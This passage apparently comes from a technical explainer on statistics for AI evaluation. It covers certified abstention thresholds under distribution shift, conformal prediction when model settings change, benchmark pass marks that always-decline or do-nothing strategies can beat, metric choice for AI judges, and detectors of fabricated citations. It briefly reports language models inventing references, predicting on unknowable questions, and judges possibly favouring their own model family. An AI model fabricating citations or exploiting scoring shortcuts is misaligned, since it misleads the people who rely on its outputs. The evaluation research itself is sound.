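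Liu and colleagues define selective risk as infinite at zero coverage, so a policy that always abstains can never be certified. Any minimum coverage above zero would also exclude that policy. A policy that always accepts can be certified if the model's error rate is safely below α.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before looking at the data, fix a list of thresholds and divide the possible inputs into cells.
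2. Estimate a weight for each cell, equal to its share of the new cases divided by its share of the calibration cases.
3. Test the risk at each threshold. An accepted wrong answer counts as 1 − α, an accepted right answer as −α and a withheld answer as 0, each multiplied by its cell's weight. An upper confidence bound on the average must be below zero by a margin that allows for errors in the weights.
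4. Test the coverage at each threshold. A lower confidence bound on the share of new cases accepted must reach β, which requires no labels.
5. Return the threshold with the highest coverage bound among those that pass both tests. If none passes, refuse and report which test failed.

Step 3 works because the weighted average is at or below zero exactly when selective risk is at or below α. If α is 10%, nine correct accepted answers offset one incorrect one.

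The weights rely on covariate shift, under which the chance of an error on a given input stays the same. They must also be bounded and constant within each cell. In the first section's example of easy and hard questions, 12% of accepted answers are wrong when half of the questions are hard, and 31% when nine in ten are. Weights of 0.2 and 1.8 recover the 31% from the calibration data if easy and hard questions have separate cells, but if they share a cell, its weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 12%.

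Label shift can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the cells depend only on the score, with one cell above the threshold and one below. When the running gate's base rate falls from 80% to 40%, answers above the threshold become less likely to be right, but the weights adjust only for how many answers fall in each cell. The estimated selective risk stays at 5.9% while the true figure rises to 27%. With enough data, the method would certify a 10% risk limit and a 40% coverage floor, even though the true risk exceeds that limit.

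Some assumption like the one behind the cells is necessary. Liu and colleagues prove that if the operator knows only an upper bound on the weights, no valid method can reliably certify every achievable pair of promises, no matter how much data it has. They also simulated a case where weights and error rates varied together inside the cells. The method issued false certificates, and its own tests did not detect the problem.

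### How often the certificate could be issued

Liu and colleagues ran at least 1,000 simulations in each of 1,024 artificial settings. A certificate was false if the threshold broke either promise.

| Method | Settings with any certificates | Settings with significantly too many false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate with true weights | 583 | 0 |
| Certificate with estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Risk certificate without a floor | 112 | 108 |
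| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 662 |
| Protection against worst-case weights | 0 | 0 |

The last method issued no false certificates only because it issued none at all. As Liu and colleagues recognise, a method can therefore get a perfect false-certificate count without certifying anything. The version with estimated weights, which is the one an operator could use, also issued no false certificates, but this result covers only eight settings. A separate run, in which none of the 16,297 certificates issued was false, provides better evidence. The method without a floor may look worse than it is, because the comparison judges it against a coverage guarantee that it doesn't offer.

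The usable version, which estimates the weights, needs far more data. In one setting, it needed 1,048,576 cases to issue a certificate every time, while the version with true weights did so with 16,384. Other differences between the two versions account for part of this 64-fold increase. Smaller cells make the covariate-shift assumption easier to satisfy but require more data. With about a million cases, the method always certified with four cells, 72% of the time with eight and never with 16 or more. The data requirement also grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the floor and the highest achievable coverage, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

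Liu and colleagues tested the method on real questions by calibrating it on SQuAD, which asks about Wikipedia passages, and applying it to NewsQA, which asks about news articles. They required at least 60% coverage with at most 10% of answers wrong. The method refused in all 1,000 runs with Llama-3-8B and all 1,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The test labels later showed that the highest coverage within the error limit was about 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek. Even with a 20% error limit, DeepSeek could have reached only 53% coverage.

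Refusing was therefore correct, and more data wouldn't have made the guarantees achievable. But the 2,000 refusals are weak evidence that the method can distinguish achievable guarantees from impossible ones, because it also refused in most artificial settings where the version with true weights could certify a guarantee. Treating the estimates as exact would have been worse. With Llama, that approach certified a guarantee in 99.9% of trials, and about 28% of the accepted answers were wrong.

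### When the model's settings change

A guarantee can also fail when the questions and correct answers stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tests eight small language models on four benchmarks under 12 combinations of numerical precision and temperature, which controls how strongly a model's probabilities favour its leading options.

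One study used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, in this case 90%. "Coverage" here means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of questions answered. Each model was tested on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Mean coverage was 0.90 when calibration used the same settings, 0.64 when it used other settings, and 0.51 when it used the worst settings for each model.

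This shift is in the model, not the class balance. The method includes every option whose probability exceeds a threshold. At a high temperature the probabilities are close together, so a correct answer may exceed the threshold even if the model ranks it low. Lowering the temperature can push its probability below the old threshold without changing which option ranks first, and correcting for a new base rate would not fix this.

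The effect depended on the dataset and the model. On a dataset of commands for mobile devices, average coverage stayed within a few points of 90%. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest fix is to calibrate separately under every setting and use the most inclusive of the resulting thresholds. This restored 90% coverage in nearly all cases, but it makes the sets larger and works only if the deployment setting was among those used for calibration. Large sets can also meet the coverage target without being informative, since a set of all the options always contains the right answer.

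Changing the prompt can have a similar effect on a gate. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrated a threshold on a standard prompt and applied it to one that asked the model to reason step by step. Selective risk rose to 20%, twice the limit. Recalibrating on the new prompt reduced it to 7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. The new prompt may also have changed the model's accuracy, so this case, unlike the audit, doesn't isolate a change in scores.

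### Reweighting for label shift

When only the class balance has changed, reweighting the calibration cases can restore a conformal guarantee. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) weight each case by its class's share of the new data divided by that class's share of the calibration data. They apply the weights to prediction sets, but the same idea works for a gate.

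In the running example, right answers fall from 80% to 40% of cases and get a weight of 0.5. Wrong answers rise from 20% to 60% and get a weight of 3. On the calibration set, accepted right answers made up 64% of cases and accepted wrong answers 4%. Reweighting changes these to 32% and 12%. The second figure is the new joint risk, and the new selective risk is 27%. This calculation needs no new labels, and the developer can then choose a stricter threshold on the reweighted data.

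The method must also account for the next case. Its class is unknown, so Podkopaev and Ramdas try each possible class in turn and give the case that class's weight. The threshold can therefore differ between classes. The guarantee holds for finite samples if the true weights are known. If the developer estimates them from unlabelled data, as the earlier section on correcting scores describes, it holds only in the limit of large samples. In a test on wine-quality ratings, known weights kept coverage close to the target, estimated weights did slightly worse, and uncorrected sets fell well short.

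Reweighting assumes label shift and requires every class in the new data to appear in the calibration data. Large weights also magnify sampling error. With 1,000 calibration answers, the reweighted joint risk of 12% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 1,000 newly labelled answers.

A developer who doesn't know the new base rate can calibrate each class separately. An overall guarantee is much weaker for a rare class. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, 90% coverage overall ensures only 50% for a class that makes up a fifth of cases. For a gate, keeping the FPR within α keeps joint risk within α at every base rate under label shift, because joint risk is (1 − π) × FPR. However, limiting the FPR does not limit selective risk, and a gate that always abstains meets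 any FPR limit because its FPR is zero.

### A separate threshold for each group

If the base rate changes because the mix of easy and hard questions changes, a developer can set a separate threshold for each group. If every group's selective risk is at most α, the overall selective risk is also at most α for any mix of groups, because it is the average of the groups' risks weighted by how many answers the gate accepts from each.

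Salem and colleagues tested this on ARC, dividing the science questions into easy, medium and hard thirds according to the model's confidence. They calibrated on equal numbers from each third and then raised the share of hard questions to half. The table gives the percentage of 500 trials in which more than 10% of accepted answers were wrong.

| | One threshold | One threshold per group |
|---|---|---|
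| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

Defining difficulty by the same score the gate uses could have exaggerated the effect. When another model's confidence defined the groups, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, while the separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

Some of these failures have causes other than the shift. Even with no change in the mix, the single threshold failed in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method was supposed to allow only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Their method probably also contributed. They measured error rates on a finite test set, so a gate with a true risk below 10% could exceed 10% by chance. They also tested 100 thresholds and chose the loosest one that passed, without correcting for the number tested. Kotte's rule avoids this problem by stopping at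 the first threshold that fails.

Separate thresholds require the system to identify each new question's group, and cases within each group must resemble the earlier ones. To certify a 10% error limit with 95% confidence, a group also needs at least 29 accepted, labeled calibration answers, even if all of them are right. Certifying five groups together, with the 5% chance of failure divided equally among them, raises the minimum to 44 per group.

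The stricter version that Salem and colleagues recommend certifies all groups together and lets larger groups cover questions that smaller ones can't. With no change in the mix, it reduced the share of questions Qwen answered from 85% to 48% and Qwen's selective risk from 7% to 2%, far below the 10% allowed. On MMLU-Pro, it exceeded the limit in only 0.6% of trials, but the system answered less than 2% of the questions. With a minimum coverage requirement, the procedure would have refused to certify a system that answered so few.

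New labels remove the need to assume a particular kind of shift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) labels a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the model's current error rate. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system abstains or hands cases over while it seeks a stronger remedy, such as retraining. The bound applies only to the period the sample came from, so later periods need new labels.

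## Pass marks that trivial strategies meet: an abstention test and a medical triage test

A pass mark chosen on one set of test questions, like a gate's threshold, can be uninformative on another. If the new set has a different mix of classes, a rule that gives every question the same answer may meet the mark. In 2026, two researchers reported faults of this kind in their own tests. One test measured whether AI agents decline unanswerable questions, and the other was a safety check for a medical triage model.

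### Questions that nobody can answer

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked language models to predict nearly random events, such as whether Bitcoin's price will be higher in 30 days. The prompt cast the model as an analyst's assistant who could give the client a prediction, search the web, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable, and declining was the right action.

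Given only the question, 12 leading models made a prediction 6.5% of the time. This rose to 14.8% when the prompt also included two prices and to 54.0% when it included a full panel of market indicators. The predictions made with the full panel scored slightly worse than answering "50%" every time would have. In a related experiment, models made predictions about as often when given panels of invented numbers (36.8%) as when given real ones (37.6%).

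If every test question were unanswerable, a model that always declines would get a perfect score. Aggarwal therefore added answerable questions about the same panels, such as whether an indicator is above 42.6. A test with only answerable questions would fail to detect a model that never declines. With "unanswerable" as the positive class, J is the share of unanswerable questions the model declines minus the share of answerable ones it declines. Given the full panel, GPT-5.4 got every answerable question right but also made a prediction on every unanswerable one, so its J was 0.

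J also counts a web search as a failure to decline. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no predictions on the unanswerable questions in that comparison, but its J was 0.67 because it searched the web a third of the time.

### A target that always declining could beat

Aggarwal then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to decline unpredictable questions and answer the rest. The 540 training cases were mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The trained model made no predictions on the 40 original market questions at any level of evidence, but when given two prices, it searched the web on 27 of them instead of declining. On questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, J ranged from 0.62 to 1 across six training runs.

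Before training any model, Aggarwal planned to judge the result by a truthfulness metric, T, the percentage of right actions minus the percentage of wrong ones. The target was +42, a score from six other models on a different set of questions with more lenient scoring.

The new test set had 216 unanswerable questions and 72 answerable ones, because each unanswerable question appeared with three amounts of evidence and each answerable one appeared once. Always declining is right on 75% of the set and wrong on 25%, so its T is +50, which beats the target.

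If π is the share of unanswerable questions, always declining has a T of 100 × (2π − 1), which reaches +42 when π is 71%. The table compares this strategy with always answering and with a partly successful model that answers every answerable question correctly and declines 60% of the unanswerable ones.

| T when the share of unanswerable questions is | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 0 | +50 |
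| Always answer, correctly where possible | 0 | −50 |
| Partly successful model (J = 0.6) | +60 | +40 |

At 75%, the partly successful model misses the target, but the model that declines everything meets it. With equal numbers of each kind, T is 100 × J for a model that either declines or answers correctly where it can, so +42 would have been a real test. Aggarwal could have had equal numbers by using only the 72 questions with the full panel alongside the 72 answerable ones.

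### Constant rules and keyword rules

After finding this fault, Aggarwal replaced T with J and published the scores of five trivial strategies. The accuracy column shows accuracy on the answerable versions of the 40 market questions.

| Strategy | J on cryptocurrency, sport and weather | Accuracy on answerable market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 0 | Never answers |
| Always answer, at random | 0 | 50% |
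| Always answer "no" | 0 | 72.5% |
| Decline questions about the future | 1 | Not applicable |
| Decline questions containing "will" | 1 | Not applicable |

"No" was the right answer to 29 of the 40 answerable market questions, so always saying "no" scores 72.5%. This baseline changes if a researcher leaves cases out. The trained model sometimes gave a probability of exactly 50%, which favors neither answer, and it did so mostly on questions whose answer was "yes". Excluding the 50% answers therefore raises the score for always saying "no" to 80.6% when the prompt has two prices, and to 91.7% when it has the full panel. Because of this skew, Aggarwal gave no full-panel score that excludes the 50% answers. Aggarwal kept them in the main result to avoid changing a scoring rule after seeing the data.

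The last two rows show a different problem. In the cryptocurrency, sport and weather sets, every unanswerable question contains the word "will" and no answerable one does. A rule that looks for this word separates the two kinds perfectly without judging what is knowable.

Every constant rule scores 0 on J, but J can't detect the keyword rule, because that rule treats the two classes differently. The keyword rule's AUROC would also be 1. Detecting the rule requires questions on which the keyword points to the wrong action.

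Aggarwal's set of 240 questions included 48 answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and 54 unanswerable questions about the present, such as what number a covered die shows. A rule that declines all questions about the future has a J of only 0.15 on the full set and 0 within each tense. The trained model declined none of the 48 and all of the 54, so it was not following that rule.

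The trained model could still be using other shortcuts, because many of the unanswerable questions contain words such as "fair", "hidden" or "covered". The result also depends on the prompt. When the format left no room for written reasoning, the model declined only 20% to 28% of the 54.

### A safety gate that approved over-triage

The second case is a gate that accepts or rejects whole models. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) presents a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda into critical, urgent and routine. A model passed the gate if its recall on critical messages (its TPR with "critical" as the positive class) was at least 0.95. Bayizere chose this measure because missing a critical case is the most serious error.

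A rule that labels every message critical has a recall of 1, so it passes this gate whatever the class mix. Its J would be 0, because J is recall minus the false positive rate, which is also 1.

One model passed the gate with a critical recall of 0.975, although it labelled 7,633 of the 7,793 urgent messages as critical and recognised fewer than 1% of them as urgent. The gate rejected another model that recognised half of the urgent messages but had a critical recall of 0.850.

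Bayizere's replacement gate has three requirements, and a model must meet all of them.

| | Requirement | Model the old gate approved | Model the old gate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on critical messages | At least 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.850 |
| Macro F1 | Above 0.667 | 0.555 | 0.772 |
| Precision on critical messages | At least 0.635 | 0.534 | 0.663 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. A model that never identifies one class scores 0 on it and at most 1 on the other two, so its average can't exceed two-thirds. The requirement rules out only complete failure on a class. As Bayizere points out, a model with a macro F1 of 0.672 could still have an F1 of 0.016 on one class.

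The precision requirement is based on a trivial strategy that labels all critical and urgent messages critical. Of those 16,755 messages, 8,962 are truly critical, so the strategy's precision is 0.5349. The approved model's precision was 0.5337, which is no better. The new gate requires a precision at least 0.10 above the trivial strategy's. Bayizere already had an automatic check for this kind of failure, but it flagged only precision below a fixed 0.5, so it did not flag this model.

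If more than 90% of the critical and urgent messages are critical, the required precision exceeds 1 and no model can pass. The gate then correctly reports "not computable" instead of failing the model, but the fixed margin already makes the requirement stricter as the critical share approaches 90%. With the present mix, and no routine messages labelled critical, a model passes if it applies the critical label to critical messages 1.5 times as often as to urgent ones. If 85% of the critical and urgent messages were critical, the model would need a ratio of 3.4. A requirement on the ratio itself would be equally strict at every mix and would never become impossible.

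Whether the rejected model was better depends on how serious each kind of error is. It told urgent from critical messages far more often, but it missed 1,341 critical messages, compared with about 225 for the approved model. Bayizere's specification counts a missed critical case as ten times as bad as any other error, though it gives no source for that figure. On that scale, the total penalty is about 17,300 for the rejected model and 10,000 for the approved one. It would be about 7,800 for the merging rule if the rule recognised every routine message. If the ten-to-one ratio is right, neither model is worth using at its current threshold. A lower threshold for the critical label might help the rejected model, but Bayizere hadn't tuned the thresholds.

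All three models that Bayizere trained fail the new gate. The scores are weak evidence of how well the models triage, because the 17,942 test messages are variations on nine sentences, only four of which are critical. Misreading one critical sentence lowers recall by 0.25, twice the difference between the two models. No clinician has checked the labels, and nobody has used the system with patients.

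### Scoring the agent that does nothing

In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) propose a check that would have caught the fault in T. Before trusting a metric, they score an agent that does nothing, and they reject the metric unless a working agent scores higher. They adopted the check after testing an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. An empty translation outscored the agent on every headline metric they had published until then.

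One of those metrics compared the translated code's output with the original's, and counted two programs that printed nothing as a perfect match. The original code printed nothing in 11 of the first 20 units, so an empty translation would average at least 0.55 on those units. Another metric counted code that PostgreSQL accepted. PostgreSQL accepts a function body without checking that the things it refers to exist, so about 78% of the acceptances proved nothing.

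Doing nothing can also score well on tests of customer-service agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in the τ-bench benchmark. In some tasks the customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a slightly lower retail figure of 5 out of 115 tasks. The score for doing nothing is roughly the base rate of tasks that need no action, so a pass mark of 40% would be a much weaker test on the airline tasks than on the retail ones.

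Sometimes the trivial strategy to worry about is one that always acts, rather than one that does nothing. A triage model that labelled every case critical would pass Bayizere's original gate, while one that never used that label would fail. Grynets and colleagues had a similar problem with a check that a model could satisfy by beating a simple rule-based baseline. The baseline scored zero on a test of classifying users' requests, so they learned almost nothing when a model beat it.

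Random behaviour is another useful comparison. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through psychology experiments, tested its checks with a script that pressed random valid keys. The script passed four checks too easily, so the developers tightened two, dropped one and replaced one. In the later run, the script passed each check in fewer than half of its sessions.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) builds the comparison into the score:

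gain = (score − trivial score)/(perfect score − trivial score).

An agent that gives only uninformative answers then scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If always declining is the trivial strategy, the target of +42 on Aggarwal's test set becomes (42 − 50)/(100 − 50), or −0.16. The minus sign makes it obvious that the target is below the score for always declining. But the formula sets only the chosen strategy to zero, and the rule that looks for "will" would still score 1.

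### Gates that never acted

A gate that never changes an answer is a constant rule, and an ordinary table of results can hide this. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, tested three gates meant to catch and replace a model's wrong answers. Two prompted the model with three different wordings of the same question and replaced its original answer if fewer than half of the new answers agreed with it. The third could use either this agreement or agreement between repeated samples.

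On 60 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the model alone got 93.3% right and the system with each of the three gates got 95.0%, although none of the gates replaced any answers. The entire gain came from one problem on which the model sometimes gave different answers to identical requests. Each system queried the model again and happened to get a correct answer to that problem.

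In MiniHouse, a simulated household where an agent moves and uses objects, the gates acted on only 1.3% to 4.3% of decisions. Systems with gates completed two or three more of the 60 tasks than the model alone. A method that sampled several actions and took a vote, with no gate to replace answers, completed four more than the model alone.

Sethi recommends publishing how often each gate fired. On GSM8K, the gates fired zero times in 60 decisions, so the experiment contains no evidence about whether their replacements help. The gates could still act in other cases, since zero firings in 60 decisions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

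Even a perfect gate couldn't have passed a conventional significance test here. In a separate check on the same 60 problems, the model made four errors, so a gate could improve at most four answers. If a gate improves k answers and makes none worse, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 0.125 for four improvements and first falls below 0.05 at six. At this error rate, a test would need about 90 problems to contain six errors, and about 180 if the gate corrected only half of the errors. As with Bayizere's precision requirement, the class mix made the pass mark impossible to meet, but Sethi's procedure didn't detect this before the experiment ran.

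In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, agreement between rewordings separated successful from failed MiniHouse attempts with an AUROC of 0.990. Yet the system that used this agreement as a gate succeeded on the same tasks as the model alone, while making more than four times as many model calls. Sethi didn't record how often the gate fired, so it isn't clear whether it never fired or its replacements were no better.

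### What to declare along with a threshold

Declaring a threshold in advance stops researchers from choosing one that their results happen to meet, but it doesn't make the threshold informative. Aggarwal fixed the target for T before training, though in private notes and not in the study's public pre-registration, and a strategy of always declining still beat the target. Sethi froze the protocol before collecting any results, but the GSM8K comparison still could not have succeeded.

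Changing a declared metric afterwards invites suspicion, though good reasons for the change can remove it. The case against T is arithmetic and doesn't depend on how the trained models performed. Their J values also suggest that they would have passed +42 comfortably, so Aggarwal had little to gain by dropping it. Bayizere wrote the new gate after seeing the old one fail and could have chosen requirements to suit a favoured model, but no model passes the new gate.

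Anyone who declares a pass mark should also report the test set's class mix or, better, give a formula that recalculates the mark when the mix changes. For T, the better of the two constant rules scores 100 × |2π − 1|, and the target could be that score plus a margin. Bayizere's precision requirement already works this way. For a gate that replaces answers, the declaration should also state how many errors the test set must contain and how often the gate must fire for the result to count.

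The declaration should also cover how missing and unreadable responses are treated. One of Aggarwal's trained models put a different label in front of its decisions, and a strict parser couldn't read 13.2% of its responses, while a more lenient one failed on only 0.5%. Aggarwal introduced the lenient parser after looking at the outputs, but applied it to every model and reported both results.

Researchers can also list trivial strategies in advance. Constant rules are all easy to include, but keyword rules are harder because someone has to think of each shortcut first. Aggarwal built the 240-question control set months before using it, but didn't decide to report it until an outside reviewer pointed out that every unanswerable question was about the future.

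## When a metric should ignore prevalence and when it must include it: AI judges and citation checkers

Aggarwal repaired a flawed test by switching to J, which ignores the class mix, while Bayizere added a requirement on precision, which depends on it. Both choices can be sound, because J measures how well a classifier separates two classes and precision is the share of alarms that are right. Either metric can suit an AI judge, since some judges measure how often a model misbehaves and others raise alarms about single responses.

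### A judge as a measuring instrument

An AI judge is a language model that labels another model's responses, for example as violating a safety policy or not. A developer can compare two models by the share of each one's responses that the judge labels as violations. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) ask which metric developers should use to choose the judge. They assume that developers can test candidate judges on a "golden set" of responses with trusted labels.

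The share of responses that a judge labels as violations, y, follows the counting equation from the section on correcting scores. If x is the true share of violations, that equation can be written as

y = FPR + J × x.

This is a straight line with slope J, so if the true rates of two models differ by Δx, their reported rates differ by J × Δx. The reported difference equals the true difference when J is 1 and is zero when J is 0. When J is negative, the models appear in the wrong order. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, which ranks judges the same way as J but has a more familiar scale.

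They also want a metric that doesn't change with the golden set's class mix or with the choice of which class to call positive. Precision and F1 depend on both. F1 also ignores acceptable responses that the judge correctly doesn't flag, although these affect the reported rate as much as any other response.

In their main example, 83 of 1,000 responses in the golden set are violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
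|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Acceptable responses flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Accuracy is an especially poor guide here, since a judge that never flagged anything would score 91.7%, higher than both A and B.

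Suppose two models have true violation rates of 10% and 5%. Judge A reports 20.6% and 17.6%, and Judge B reports 12.4% and 10.0%. Judge A preserves 3.1 points of the five-point difference, and Judge B 2.5. Both judges overstate the violation rates, so a developer who needs the true rates would have to solve the equation for x.

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons, each with three candidate judges and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. They counted how often the judge that scored best on each metric was also the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order.

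| Metric used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The loss from using accuracy more than doubled when violations in the golden set went from common to very rare (between 0.5% and 5%), while the loss from balanced accuracy rose only slightly. But the simulation drew each judge's TPR and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than chance. Balanced accuracy is good at rejecting these judges because they score below 0.5. Developers rarely have to choose among judges that bad, so balanced accuracy's advantage could be smaller with realistic candidates.

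### The slope is only half of the comparison

J measures how much of a difference survives, but a developer also needs to tell that difference from sampling noise. A reported share y, based on n responses, has a variance of y(1 − y)/n. A judge that raises more false alarms usually has a larger y, and so a noisier one. The number of responses needed to tell apart two models with similar violation rates is therefore roughly proportional to

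y(1 − y)/J².

This removes Judge A's advantage in the example. With 1,000 responses from each of the models with rates of 10% and 5%, the difference Judge A reports is 1.75 times its standard error and Judge B's is 1.74 times, because Judge B's smaller difference comes with proportionally less noise. When violation rates are below about 7%, Judge B needs slightly fewer responses than Judge A, and above that it needs more.

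A second example from Collot and colleagues counts more strongly against their recommendation. The violation rate is 20%. One judge has a TPR of 0.25 and an FPR of 0.025, and the other has a TPR of 0.20 and no false positives. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for the first judge, at 0.61 compared with 0.60. But comparing models with violation rates near 20% would take about a third more responses with the first judge than with the second.

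A better metric for this purpose is the Matthews correlation, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here the judge's label and the true one. It equals

J × √(π(1 − π)/(y(1 − y))),

where π is the true violation rate. For a given π, the judge with the higher Matthews correlation needs fewer responses to detect a small difference. The two judges in the first example score 0.427 and 0.423, which is almost a tie, and those in the second score 0.35 and 0.41. The simulation did not include this metric. Collot and colleagues do mention, among the limitations of balanced accuracy, that statistical methods for removing a judge's bias save many labels only if the judge correlates strongly with the truth.

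So prevalence matters even when the task is to compare models, but the relevant prevalence is the violation rate in the models' responses. The golden set's class mix is an arbitrary result of how someone collected it, and it affects the choice of judge when that choice is based on accuracy or F1. A developer can measure TPR and FPR on the golden set, then calculate the Matthews correlation at the violation rate expected in the comparison. If that rate is unknown, balanced accuracy is a reasonable substitute.

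Having few violations in a golden set also makes any metric less reliable for choosing between judges. With only 83 violations, the 0.12 difference in J between the first two judges has a standard error of about 0.07, if their errors are independent. J doesn't depend on the class mix, but estimates of it are still uncertain when one class has few examples.

All of this assumes that a judge has the same TPR and FPR on every model, which Collot and colleagues acknowledge may be false. Judges can favor responses from their own model family. In the example with rates of 10% and 5%, if Judge A's FPR were 17.7% instead of 14.5% on the better model's responses, the judge would report the same violation rate for both models, however many responses it labelled.

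### The same judges as alarms

Suppose a developer uses one of these judges to flag responses for human review. A flag multiplies the odds of a violation by TPR/FPR, which is about 5.2 for Judge A and 7.5 for Judge B. Judge B's flags are therefore more often right at every prevalence.

| Share of responses that are violations | Precision, Judge A | Precision, Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 88% |
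| 8.3% | 32% | 41% |
| 1% | 5% | 7% |

Higher precision doesn't settle the choice either, because Judge A finds more violations. In the golden set, it catches 16 more than Judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra catch. Judge A is therefore the better choice if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. When only 1% of responses are violations, it raises about 36 more false alarms per extra catch. A developer who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should use Judge A at the golden set's prevalence but Judge B at 1%, even though neither judge has changed and balanced accuracy favors Judge A in both cases.

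### Finding fabricated citations

Checking references for fabrications is a task of this second kind. Language models sometimes invent plausible references, and some end up in published papers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well automated checkers find them. It contains 2,526 references, some genuine and the rest faulty in one of 14 ways, such as an invented identifier, another paper's authors or a title with a word or two wrong. Twelve language models checked each reference with the same prompt and no search tool.

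In the main test set, 54.2% of the references were fabricated or faulty. A conference that checks its submissions would find far fewer, and Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic figure. They report precision at this stated prevalence, using Bayes' rule:

precision at π = π × TPR/(π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

TPR and FPR come from the test set, and π comes from the intended use. The table shows precision at both rates for five of the twelve models.

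| | TPR | FPR | J | Precision at 54.2% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 0.43 | 92% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 0.75 | 87% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 0.43 | 71% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.896 | 0.623 | 0.27 | 63% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.21 | 61% | 2.6% |

On the test set, 71% of GPT-5.1's flags are right. But among 10,000 references, 200 of them fabricated, it would flag 167 of the fabricated ones and about 4,000 genuine ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches 91% of fabrications, but when 2% of references are fabricated, its precision is barely above the 2% it would get by flagging everything. Opus 4.7 catches about as many fabrications with less than a quarter of the false positives, so a high detection rate doesn't have to come with such low precision.

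Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 have the same J, and therefore the same balanced accuracy, but Gemini's flags are right four times as often at 2% prevalence. F1 on the test set is more misleading for someone who cares about precision, because it ranks Gemini (0.627) below GPT-5.1 (0.766). Flagging every reference would score 0.70, so F1 also ranks the model with the most reliable flags below a rule that ignores the input.

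Kim and colleagues point out that TPR/FPR determines how the models rank by precision, so the ranking is the same at every prevalence. The best choice of model can still change. When 2% of references are fabricated, switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Opus 4.7 adds about 12 false alarms for each extra fabrication caught. When half are fabricated, the switch adds one false alarm for every four extra fabrications caught. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a low FPR when fabrications are rare and reviewers have little time, and a high TPR when fabrications are common or missing one would do serious harm.

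Much of the false-positive problem comes from how a checker treats missing evidence. When Kim and colleagues gave some models access to bibliographic databases, the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although genuine papers are often missing from one database or another. A separate test used three databases and a fixed rule for matching titles. Flagging a reference when any database lacked it gave a false-positive rate of 72.9%. Flagging it only when all three lacked it cut that rate to 4.9%, but detection fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, because many faulty references contain the title of a real paper. At a base rate of 2%, the stricter rule would raise precision from about 2% to 9%.

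The best results came from combining a rule-based checker with a language model that examined only the references the checker couldn't settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this combination caught 99.0% of fabrications with a false positive rate of 3.7%. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be about 35%. Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based checker alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper bound.

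### How far to trust precision at a stated prevalence

A balanced test set overstates precision when positives are rarer in use, because it contains too few negatives that could be falsely flagged relative to positives. In an example from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a detector with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a precision of 90% on balanced data but only 44% when 8% of cases are harmful.

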